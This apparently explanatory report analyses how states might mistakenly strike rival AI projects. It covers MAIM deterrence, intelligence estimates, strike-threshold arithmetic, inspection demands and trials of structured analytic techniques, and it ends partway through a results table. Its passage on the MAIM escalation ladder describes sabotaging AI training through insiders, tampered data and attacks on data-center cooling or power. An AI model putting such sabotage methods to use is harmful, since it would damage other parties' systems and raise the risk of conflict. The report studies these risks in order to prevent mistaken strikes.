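# Safeguards against mistaken strikes on AI projects: intelligence methods, decision rules and questions to the rival

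## How a mistaken estimate could lead to a strike on an AI project

A mistaken strike on an AI project happens when one state attacks another's project because it wrongly believes the project is a threat. An AI project is a state's or a company's effort to build the most capable AI systems, including its data centers, staff and models. A strike can be a physical attack, such as a drone hitting a data center, or sabotage by cyber or covert means, such as an implant that quietly spoils the training of a model.

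A belief about a rival's AI project usually reaches a leader as an intelligence estimate, a formal judgment by analysts about what is true or likely. Governments can try to catch a wrong estimate before anyone acts on it by giving the same evidence to a second team of analysts, appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view, making their own forces wait, or asking the rival government what it is doing. Nearly all the evidence on how well these methods work comes from nuclear weapons and conventional war, and some of it applies less well to AI because, for example, satellites can count missile silos but can't show what an AI model is able to do.

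### Who has proposed strikes, and why

The best-known argument for attacking AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

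Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds it and keeps control of it could dominate all the others. If the state loses control, the result could be a catastrophe for everyone. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging it would be relatively easy. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance should therefore expect sabotage, and that prospect should deter it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and present it partly as a policy and partly as a description of the situation they think the leading AI powers are already in.

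They also set out a ladder of measures. The first is espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model itself, so that the finished system performs poorly and its builders may not know why. Then come open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it, followed by physical attacks on data centers, which the three thought would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A wrong estimate does less harm on the lower rungs, so a government will probably check its estimate less carefully before using them.

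MAIM's proponents attach safeguards of their own, and critics doubt that the scheme would be stable, but the fear behind it is now common in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would hold lasting dominance. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research institute RAND, say the same expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage drives an all-out AGI race, which they consider a serious danger to the United States itself. In December 2025, a survey of the American debate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found positions that went as far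 as military preemption to keep anyone from building AGI.

Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, directly discusses intervention against China in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by infiltration or cyberattack, that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that conventional munitions would be enough to bomb data centers. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. This makes the strategic choices easier to study, but it leaves out the problem of how an intelligence service would find out whether the assumption is true.

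Even an attacker that was right on that point could be wrong about whether the project was a threat. CNAS argues that the first state to build AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at an acceptable cost, and that this would sometimes fail. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists a more specific obstacle, which is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence because it would have to neutralize a rival's weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. But whether the threat is real may make little difference to the risk of war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) grant that a dramatic AI-driven shift in the balance of power may be technically impossible, but argue that adversaries may still become more likely to take extreme preventive action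 if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat.

Data centers have already been attacked for reasons unrelated to AI capability. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

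### A hypothetical case

Suppose a rival's data center triples its power draw, the rival's researchers stop publishing, and an intelligence service then intercepts a message that mentions a breakthrough.

The alarming interpretation is that the rival has found a new method and is secretly training a system that will give it a decisive advantage. Each clue is consistent with this, and silence from scientists has correctly indicated a secret project before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer published work on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

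Each clue also has an ordinary explanation. Power draw rises when a company trains a larger model, but also when it serves an existing model to more customers, and one building can do both kinds of work along with ordinary cloud services. Companies stop publishing to protect trade secrets. A "breakthrough" may be a cheaper way to cool chips, or a boast. An approaching launch of a big commercial product would explain the extra computing, the ban on publication and the excited messages, so the three clues may not be independent evidence of a secret weapon.

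Signs such as heat from a building or a gap in journal publications are only indirect evidence of what an attacker would most want to know. Participants in an expert discussion summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) thought that even published benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted to know whether a system can automate a large part of research and development, work on its own over long periods, or change military outcomes.

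### From collection to strike

Errors can enter at any of the six stages between the tripled power draw and an attack on the building: collection, analysis, estimate, briefing, decision and strike.

Intelligence agencies collect evidence from satellites, intercepts, human sources and published papers. They tend to find more about whatever they are already watching. Once a data center is on a watch list, it gets more satellite passes and more intercepts, so evidence about it accumulates, while agencies collect nothing on a project they aren't watching. The rival may also plant evidence to look stronger than it is.

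In the analysis stage, people decide what the clues mean. The usual danger is that they settle on one explanation early and interpret all new evidence to fit it. For example, an analyst learns nothing from the missing papers if they take them as proof of secrecy but would have taken many papers as cover for a secret project.

The conclusion then goes into a written estimate. Several agencies often have to agree on it, and a serious disagreement can be reduced to a footnote. With AI, the drafters also face technical claims that few of them can check. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about rival American and Chinese AI programs in which participants found that they had to judge whether China's timetable was based on true claims about AI capabilities.

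At the briefing, someone who often didn't do the analysis condenses the estimate for a leader who has only minutes to spare. "Probably, though the evidence is thin" easily becomes "probably". Estimates can also be politicized, meaning that people distort them, or select and use them, to suit a policy. This can happen before the briefing, through pressure on the drafters, or during it, through the choice of what the leader hears.

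The decision depends heavily on decision time, which is how long the leader has to choose after a warning. A leader has minutes to respond to an incoming missile but probably weeks or months to respond to a training run, unless the leader believes that the rival is about to finish. That belief is also an estimate, and it may be based on the same thin evidence as the leader's other estimates.

Finally, forces or cyber operators carry out the order. A bomber crew can still call off the strike after a last look at the target. Sabotage is harder to stop because it can use the same access as espionage, so an agency that has entered the data center's network to watch it is already in a position to damage it. The later stages, in which officials are briefed and can reconsider, may then be very short.

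The safeguards act at different points along this chain.

| Safeguard | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Structured analytic techniques: written, step-by-step procedures for weighing evidence | Analysis | Make analysts test each clue against every explanation |
| Competitive analysis: a second team reaches its own estimate from the same evidence | Analysis, estimate | Expose conclusions that depend on who drew them |
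| Red cells, which challenge the accepted view or argue from the rival's side, and devil's advocates, who argue against the prevailing judgment whatever they believe | Estimate, briefing | Put the best contrary case in front of drafters and leaders |
| Analysts' independence from policymakers | Estimate, briefing | Keep leaders' wishes out of the judgment |
| Procedural brakes: a required delay, review or further consent | Decision | Leave time for doubts and new evidence |
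| Requests for clarification: direct questions to the rival government | Decision, with the answer going back to collection | Obtain evidence that only the rival can give |
| Inspection demands | Decision, with the findings going back to collection | Replace inference with observation |

### Two ways to be wrong

The opposite of a mistaken strike is a missed threat, in which a government judges a real danger harmless and does not act. In the hypothetical case, an attack on a data center that was only serving more customers would be a mistaken strike. The watching government would miss a threat if it attributed the clues to a product launch when the rival was really about to gain a decisive advantage.

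Unless a government gets better evidence or uses its evidence better, it can reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. If it demands near-certainty before it attacks, it will seldom bomb a harmless building but will often act too late against a dangerous one. The right balance depends on how bad each error would be. This determines the strike threshold, the probability of a real threat above which attacking has a lower expected loss than waiting.

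The number of attacks a safeguard prevents is a poor measure of its value, because a rule of always waiting would prevent every mistaken strike but fail in every real emergency.

Both errors are easier to make with AI than with nuclear weapons. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear test, but CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither a discrete event nor an observable one. IAPS expects that China would probably have time to notice and respond to an American lead if AI advanced to superintelligence over months or years, but that an unexpected jump, for instance from a large algorithmic advance, could catch it unawares. IAPS thinks such a jump would be surprising, given the fairly steady trend. A government that gives the jump more weight has a reason to act on weaker evidence, which would make mistaken strikes more likely.

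### Probability and confidence

Readers of an estimate often confuse probability, which is how likely the analysts think something is, with confidence, which is how good they think the basis for that judgment is. Confidence depends on the quality and number of the sources and on how much of the reasoning rests on assumption.

US intelligence agencies have written definitions for likelihood and confidence. In the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts express confidence separately, usually as low, moderate or high. The directive bars them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

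Suppose two analysts each put the chance that the data center houses a dangerous secret project at 60 percent. One has the power figures, the missing papers and a single intercepted message. The other also has an engineer inside the project, the purchase orders for its chips and a record of what it has been training. A single new fact, such as the company's plan to launch a product next month, might lower the first analyst's estimate to 20 percent but barely change the second's. Low confidence means that more checking could change the estimate. A leader who hears only "60 percent" cannot tell whether confidence is low, and one who hears "high confidence" may take it for near-certainty, even though analysts can have high confidence that something is improbable.

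High confidence can also be misplaced. In October 2002 US analysts had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, but after the 2003 invasion inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. For AI, confidence ought to be low at present, if only because experts disagree so much. Participants in the FAS discussion, for example, gave widely varying estimates of when AGI will arrive.

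### Three tests of success

A safeguard can do its own job well and still fail to prevent a mistaken strike. Three questions separate the ways in which that happens, and they apply to every tool in the table:

1. Did the tool make the estimate more accurate?
2. Did the result reach the decision-maker?
3. Did it change the decision?

An accurate estimate gives a higher probability when the threat is real and a lower one when it is not. A tool that only makes analysts more cautious does not improve accuracy, because it prevents some mistaken strikes but misses more real threats. Experimenters can measure accuracy by setting problems whose answers they know, but historians often have to wait decades for the rival's archives and sometimes never learn whether an estimate was right. A procedure that delays a decision improves accuracy only if somebody uses the time to learn more.

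Governments keep briefing papers and minutes, which makes it easier to establish whether the result reached the decision-maker. The result's effect on the decision is the hardest to know, because nobody can observe what the leader would have done without it.

Suppose a second team studies the data center and correctly lowers the estimated probability of a dangerous project from 70 to 30 percent. If the briefer reports only that "analysts differ", the leader never hears the better estimate. If the leader does hear it and orders the attack anyway, the cause may be stubbornness, or 30 percent may still be above the leader's threshold for a strike. In the latter case, better analysis could have helped only by lowering the estimate below that threshold.

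## Theory: what a second opinion, a delay or a question is worth

A leader who hears that a rival's AI project is probably dangerous can strike, wait, or get more information first. In decision theory, the value of that information is how much it lowers the leader's expected loss (the average loss weighted by probability), so information that couldn't change the decision has no value. The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units, but they show how the quantities depend on one another.

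### The strike threshold

The project is a real threat with probability p. The state loses M if it leaves a real threat alone. If it strikes, it loses R to retaliation whether or not the project was dangerous, and it stops a real threat with probability s. If it strikes a harmless project, it also loses W, for instance because it has made an enemy and alienated its allies.

Waiting therefore costs pM on average. Striking costs R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)W, because a strike that fails leaves the threat in place. Striking has the lower expected loss when

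p > (R + W) / (W + sM)

If M = 100, W = 50, R = 10 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a version of this test in a footnote about surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He compared the odds of the danger with the cost of erroneously attacking divided by the cost of erroneously failing to attack. In the example, attacking a harmless project costs 60. Leaving a real threat alone costs 100, which is 40 more than attacking it would. The odds of a real threat must therefore be better than 60 to 40 to justify an attack.

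The threshold rises quickly with the harm from retaliation, R. It is 0.8 if R is 30, and once R reaches sM, the harm that a strike can be expected to prevent, no degree of certainty justifies striking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to think that China and the United States are in this position. Both have nuclear weapons, which makes R very large, and a strike might not eliminate the rival's program, which makes s small.

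A large enough M reverses the conclusion. At M = 1,000, with the other figures unchanged, the threshold falls to about 0.11. Someone who expects a rival's superintelligence to end their country's independence will use a figure like that, and Patell and Guest allow that a government might risk nuclear war to avoid that outcome. They also note that writers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with MAIM's proponents at the high end. Much of that disagreement can be read as a dispute about M and R, which a second team of analysts could not settle by studying a data center.

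Sabotage has a lower threshold than bombing because it usually provokes less retaliation and does less damage if the target is harmless. With R = 2, W = 10 and s = 0.3, the threshold is 0.3, half the figure for the physical strike. This helps explain why *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone and would be dangerously unstable. Without an option whose consequences it could accept, a government would have to rely on the one that does the most harm when used by mistake.

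*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares nuclear deterrence with a race to AGI in a formal model. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the attacker's loss from the strike itself, D is the destruction from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the enemy completely. If I = 10 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 120 when π is one half and more than 1,000 when π is one tenth. In the model, nothing similar restrains the race to AGI, because the winner dominates everyone else and the loser can't retaliate, so holding back doesn't make a state safer. That result assumes total dominance, and it concerns the decision to race, not the decision to strike a rival's project. A state whose data centers have just been bombed still has its missiles, so the threat of retaliation still restrains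 a would-be attacker.

### How far to trust the estimate

Suppose the analysts report p = 0.7. That is above the threshold of 0.6, so the leader should strike, but only if 0.7 is roughly right. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Because the first gap is larger, at 33 points compared with 22, Friedman concludes that officials are especially prone to believing false statements.

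If estimates about AI projects were equally overconfident, even a reported 90 percent would fall short of the threshold in the example. But the officials were answering a survey quickly, and more work goes into written intelligence estimates. Friedman cites a study that found 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts to be underconfident. A leader therefore can't discount every estimate by the same amount, but lowering p from 0.7 to 0.55 would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

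### The value of an independent review

At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 60 for striking at once and 70 for waiting. Now suppose a second team reviews the case, is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the threat is real, and makes errors that are independent of the first team's.

The second team will report a threat in 62 cases out of 100, of which 56 are real threats and 6 are not. A report of a threat therefore raises p to 56/62, or about 0.90. In the other 38 cases the team finds no threat, but 14 of those projects are dangerous, so p falls to 14/38, or about 0.37. The leader strikes if the team reports a threat and waits if it doesn't. The expected loss is 0.62 × 60 + 0.38 × 36.8, or about 51.2.

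The review is therefore worth 8.8. A review that is wrong one time in five thus provides about half the value of perfect knowledge, which would reduce the loss to 42. The value drops sharply as the review becomes less accurate. If the second team is right less than about 61 percent of the time, p stays above 0.6 even after it finds no threat, and the leader strikes whatever the team reports.

A good review can also be useless because the threshold is too low. With the sabotage figures above, p = 0.37 is still over the threshold of 0.3, so the leader would go ahead after either answer. The same is true of a physical strike if M is 1,000. Governments that regard the threat as overwhelming, or see little downside to the chosen method, have little reason to commission a second opinion, even an accurate one.

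### When the second team repeats the first team's mistake

Independence is hard to achieve. Both teams may rely on the same intercepted message, have the same training, or know which answer the leader expects. Suppose the reviewers repeat the first team's conclusion three times in four and otherwise judge for themselves. Fewer than 10 reviews in 100 then find no threat, and the value of the review falls from 8.8 to 2.2.

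The more dangerous effect is that a leader who doesn't know the reviewers were copying will be far too confident when the teams agree. Agreement from an independent team should raise p from 0.70 to 0.90, but agreement from the copying team should raise it only to about 0.73.

Friedman's survey gives a reason to expect shared errors even between teams that never communicate. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, and the pattern held for civilians and military officers and for Americans and non-Americans. A second team from the same profession would probably lean in the same direction. A government could reduce the shared error by choosing a second team that uses different sources as well as different people. In the hypothetical data center case, a team with the company's chip purchase orders would add more than another team looking at the same power figures.

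Few people may be able to judge the technical evidence about an AI project, and those people have often worked at the same few companies. Their agreement about what a training run can produce would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

### The price of waiting

During a review, the leader may lose the chance to strike because the rival finishes its system or moves it somewhere safer. The leader can then only wait, with an expected loss of 70. If q is the probability of losing the chance, the expected loss from waiting for the review is 51.2 + 18.8q, which is less than 60 as long as q is below about 47 percent. For the copying review, the limit is about 18 percent.

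This assumes that the option to strike is equally likely to disappear whether the project is harmless or dangerous. It may be more likely to disappear when the project is dangerous, since only a rival close to a breakthrough can complete it. If the option can disappear only when the project is dangerous, the leader should wait for the independent review only if a dangerous project has less than about a 39 percent chance of escaping a strike.

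Those limits are generous, but a delay in which nobody learns anything has no benefit to offset the risk. Each 10 percent chance of losing the option then makes the expected result worse by 1 in the example.

Formal work on changing balances of power suggests that states can learn as time passes. Many models of preventive war assume that states know in advance how power will shift, but in *Peaceful Uncertainty* they have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. They still sometimes go to war, but less often than the older models predict, because they keep updating their estimates.

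*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that uses limited containment short of war in the meantime. Containment reduces what a rising state gains by pretending to be friendly, so its cooperative behavior becomes better evidence of its real aims. Controls on chip exports might work this way for AI, since they would limit the rival's growth while the government watched how it behaved. But a sudden jump in capability could leave too little time to gather this evidence.

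### Demanding an inspection

A demand for inspection can be treated like a review, with the rival's answer as the evidence. Suppose a state with something dangerous to hide refuses 90 percent of the time, and a state with a harmless project refuses 60 percent of the time. Starting at p = 0.7, 100 demands would produce on average 63 refusals from dangerous projects and 18 from harmless ones, so a refusal raises p only to 63/81, or about 0.78. Consent is more informative, lowering p to 7/19, or about 0.37, but it comes in only 19 cases out of 100.

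If the leader strikes after a refusal and waits after consent, the expected loss is 55.6, an improvement of 4.4. If inspectors then visited every consenting project and always found the truth, the improvement would be 7.2. Both figures are below the value of the independent review, because the owners of a large share of harmless projects refuse. If only 20 percent of them refused, the improvement would be 11.6 even without inspections.

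Demands can also cause mistaken strikes. Suppose p starts at 0.55, so the leader would have waited. A refusal raises p to about 0.65, above the threshold, and the leader strikes. In 27 cases out of 100, the demand leads to a strike on a harmless project that the leader would otherwise have left alone. The expected loss still falls slightly, from 55 to 51.4, because the strikes also stop some real threats. But that gain depends on the guess that harmless states refuse 60 percent of the time. If they refused 80 percent of the time, a refusal would raise p only to about 0.58, and the leader should still wait.

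### Why a state with nothing to hide refuses

Secrecy is the simplest reason to refuse inspection, and it applies strongly to AI. Inspectors who could establish what a model does would probably learn how the company trained it, and they would also have a good idea of how to sabotage the building. Pride matters too. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), which models arms inspections, includes "loss of face" among the costs that an inspected state may bear.

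Their main subject is a third reason, which they call "deterrence by doubt". In their model, a big power faces a small power that may have tried to build advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be a dove who doesn't want to attack, a hawk who will attack regardless, or an opportunist who will attack if the small power turns out to be unarmed. The small power knows which weapons it has, and it can let in inspectors who never make mistakes.

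If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power can expect an opportunist to attack it, so it always tries to arm. Without inspections, the opportunist's doubt protects the small power even if it has no weapons, and under some conditions it is less likely to build them. Baliga and Sjöström find that a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspection, always increases the risk that the small power will arm. They also find that only opportunists send it, because doves and hawks don't need the answer, so the small power has good reason to suspect that the sender might attack if the small power proves weak.

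Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

Their result needs adapting for AI, because the serious mistake in their model is attacking a state that turns out to be armed, whereas a mistaken strike on an AI project hits a harmless one. Under MAIM, a weak project should also be safer than a strong one, so its owner would gain by proving its weakness. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, shows that a state with one enemy that attacks weakness and another that attacks growing strength may choose to stay ambiguous, depending on how hawkish the two are and how good their intelligence is. A government would have the same problem if it wanted one neighbor to believe in its AI-guided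 defenses and a distant rival to believe that its AI project was modest.

Consent to inspection is also limited evidence, because inspectors may establish what a project can do today, but the attacker usually fears what the rival will do once it is far stronger. Patell and Guest call part of this difficulty the type shift problem. A government's aims can change as its personnel change or its power grows, so a sincere assurance today may not hold later. They think reassurance is still feasible, because a fearful government is unlikely to be certain that dominance through AI is possible, that the rival will achieve it, and that the rival would then use it to destroy other states. If each of those had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be 51 percent, below the threshold in the example.

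### Preventive war when the rival's choices are hidden

The arithmetic so far treats p as fixed, but the rival chooses whether to build the dangerous thing, and it considers the risk of a strike. Debs and Monteiro (2014) modeled this choice in *Known Unknowns* for military investments that would cause a large, rapid shift in power. If other states can see the investment, peace prevails, because a state considering it knows it would be attacked and doesn't invest. If the investment is hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it before the others find out. The others know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

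Debs and Monteiro's result is a strong argument for making AI projects easier to observe, but it applies only partly to them. Peace under full visibility depends on a believable threat to attack, and that threat is weak where retaliation pushes the threshold to 1 or above. Their argument also concerns deliberate military investment, whereas companies build much of the world's AI capacity for commercial reasons and would do so even without any plan to shift the balance of power.

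Schelling dealt with a different danger, in which each side might attack only because it fears that the other is about to. He first published the analysis as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He found that between two calculating players who can see each other's situation, the fear doesn't grow step by step as each side worries about the other's worry. In one version, peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking alone 0.5, being attacked alone −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. Neither side chooses to attack if that chance is below one half for both, but both attack at once if it is above one half for either.

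Gradual escalation returns when the players rely on imperfect warning systems. A system that is quicker to recognize an attack is also more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. When one side makes its system more sensitive, the other faces a greater risk of an accidental attack and tends to make its own more sensitive. Both end up worse off than if they had agreed to accept slower warnings. Such an agreement is hard to enforce, because neither side can see how long the other would wait to be sure. Schelling proposed working on things that both sides could observe, and thought a richer state might even pay to improve its opponent's warning system.

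A required delay before a strike on an AI project may prevent a mistake by the government that adopts it, but it does little to calm the rival unless the rival can see the rule and believes it. A rival that expects no delay may hide its data centers or rush its work, and the watching government would see either response as further evidence of a threat.

### Does preventing one error cause the other?

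In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that organizational reforms can't prevent intelligence failures. In his view, the usual remedies, including devil's advocates, competing advocates and assuming the worst, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. FAS's *In Print* (2007) gives an example from his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*. After the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, overseers wanted tighter limits on sharing information about secret operations, but after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the main recommendation was to share more.

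Betts's argument implies that safeguards against mistaken strikes will lead to more missed threats. We can test this with the figures in the example. Each row shows what would happen in 100 cases that start at p = 0.7.

| Rule | Mistaken strikes | Missed threats | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 30 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Strike only if a copying review reports a threat | 24 | 3.5 | 57.8 |
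| Strike only if the rival refuses inspection | 18 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Strike only if an independent review, right 80 percent of the time, reports a threat | 6 | 14 | 51.2 |
| The same, with a review right 90 percent of the time | 3 | 7 | 46.6 |

Every safeguard in the table leads to some missed threats that striking at once would avoid, as Betts's argument predicts. A safeguard can still reduce the total loss. The 80 percent review prevents 24 mistaken strikes, each a loss of 60, and adds 14 missed threats, each a loss of 40. Raising the review's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent halves both errors. Schelling had already argued that more money and ingenuity can reduce both errors in warning systems.

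Whether a review reduces mistaken strikes also depends on what the leader would have done without it. Starting at p = 0.55, a leader without a review waits, which leads to no mistaken strikes and 55 missed threats in 100 cases. The 80 percent review would cut missed threats to 11 but lead to 9 mistaken strikes. Such a review makes decisions better on average, but a government that adopted it only to prevent mistaken strikes would sometimes get more of them.

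Even the best rule in the table goes wrong in 10 cases out of 100, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the analysis was bad. Friedman gives the example of a general who estimates a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. One battle isn't enough to tell whether the general judged badly or was just unlucky.

Betts also pointed to drawbacks that the table leaves out. Giving officials with opposing views equal standing strengthens bad arguments as well as good ones, and a leader who isn't an expert has trouble choosing between experts who disagree. A warning that proves wrong can also discredit the person who gave it. In May 1973 the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, expected an Arab attack that didn't come. He later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues that October, when he was right.

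Betts blamed leaders for most major failures, because they often dismiss correct estimates. If the leader in the example ignored half of the second team's findings of no threat, the value of the independent review would fall from 8.8 to 4.4, however good the analysis was.

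## Experiments on structured analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies try to improve their initial assessments mostly by teaching analysts structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for weighing evidence. Researchers have tested one of these, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), far more than the rest. It has mostly failed to make people more accurate, and simple arithmetic applied to analysts' answers afterwards has worked better.

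### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He drew on psychologists' findings that people rely on quick intuitive judgments, which go wrong in predictable ways. ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favored explanation and discount evidence against it.

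Such methods were largely optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that a US law of 2004 then required agencies to use structured techniques, Britain and other allies made similar reforms, and most training programs for analysts adopted the techniques. The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009) calls ACH highly effective when there is a lot of data to absorb, but the 2018 paper points out that the primer cites no evidence for this.

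The techniques in the *Primer* fall into three groups. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian ones such as devil's advocacy challenge the current view, and imaginative ones explore new perspectives and scenarios. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a review for RAND, lists the four techniques below as the most common. The match between technique and error is approximate because most techniques address several errors.

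| Technique | What analysts do | Main error it targets | Use in the data center case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured brainstorming | Generate ideas as a group, following set rules | Groupthink: members prefer agreement and keep doubts to themselves | Someone suggests that a product launch explains the clues |
| Key assumptions check | Write down what a judgment takes for granted and question each item | Mirror imaging: expecting foreign leaders to act as one's own would | Analysts ask why they think only a military project would stop publishing |
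| ACH | Rate each piece of evidence against every explanation | Confirmation bias | See the matrix below |
| Indicators | Agree in advance on signs to watch for, and review them regularly | Anchoring: staying too close to the first judgment | Analysts decide now what they should see next month if a launch is coming |

### ACH in the data center case

The version of ACH that British analysts learned for the main trial has eight steps:

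1. List all the possible explanations, so that only one of them can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The explanation whose total is closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
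6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

The matrix below uses the three clues from the hypothetical case and adds two invented ones.

| Evidence | Secret project near a decisive advantage | New commercial model near launch | Existing model serving more customers |
|---|---|---|---|
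| Power draw has tripled | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Researchers have stopped publishing | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| An intercepted message mentions a breakthrough | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Internet traffic to the building has not risen | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| The company is hiring sales staff for a launch | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **0** | **−2** |

The power draw and the message fit all three explanations equally well, so the analyst removes them at step 4. Removing such evidence is the best thing about the method, because an analyst who already suspected a secret project would probably have counted both as support for it. Without them, the commercial launch ranks first.

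The scoring rule also has weaknesses. In the same matrix, the researchers' silence fits a secret project better than it fits the other explanations, but it changes no total because only negative ratings count. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would take the silence into account. If silence is four times as likely from a secret project as from a company that is only serving more customers, the rule multiplies the odds of the first explanation against the second by four.

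Heuer's rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can disprove a theory but never prove it. Mandel and his coauthors think the rule misapplies his view, which was about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A single fact could rarely refute the claim that a particular country is building a particular weapon.

ACH also leaves out the base rate, meaning how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose one in twenty data centers with a sudden jump in power draw housed a dangerous secret project, and further evidence about one of them were four times as likely from such a project as from an innocent one. The probability that it housed a dangerous project would then be 4/23, about 17 percent. Nobody knows the base rate for AI projects, but most rapid growth in computing is commercial, and a method that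 omits this fact will tend to overstate the threat.

The rule also favors theories about deception, which get few negative ratings because they can explain almost any innocent sign. If the analyst decides that the sales staff are a cover story, for example, the −1 becomes 0 and the secret project ties for first place. Step 6 should alert a careful analyst that the ranking depends on one item.

Mandel and his coauthors also give an example of how personal habit can change the ranking even when analysts agree about the evidence. Three analysts agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and that three items count more heavily against B. All three score A at −5, but they differ in how readily they give a −2, so they score B at −6, −5 and −3. The first ranks A as more likely, the second has a tie and the third ranks B as more likely.

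### The trial with fifty analysts

The most direct test of ACH on working analysts is a randomized trial at a British intelligence organization. Mandel and his coauthors analyzed the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) analyzed their written work. Both papers cover the same fifty people doing the same task, so they do not independently confirm each other.

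The analysts had an average age of 28 and an average of 14 months in the job. Half took their organization's half-day ACH course and then used the method on the task. The other half did the task before their training, in whatever way they liked.

All participants read about a man captured in a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They received twelve facts about him, such as the language he spoke, and the share of each tribe that had each trait. They could assume that everything he had told his captors was true. They had to give the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the traits are independent, the correct answer under Bayes' rule is 46 percent for the most likely tribe and 31, 15 and 8 percent for the others.

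| Measure | ACH group | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities (random guessing gives 0.33) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100 percent | 177 percent | 154 percent |
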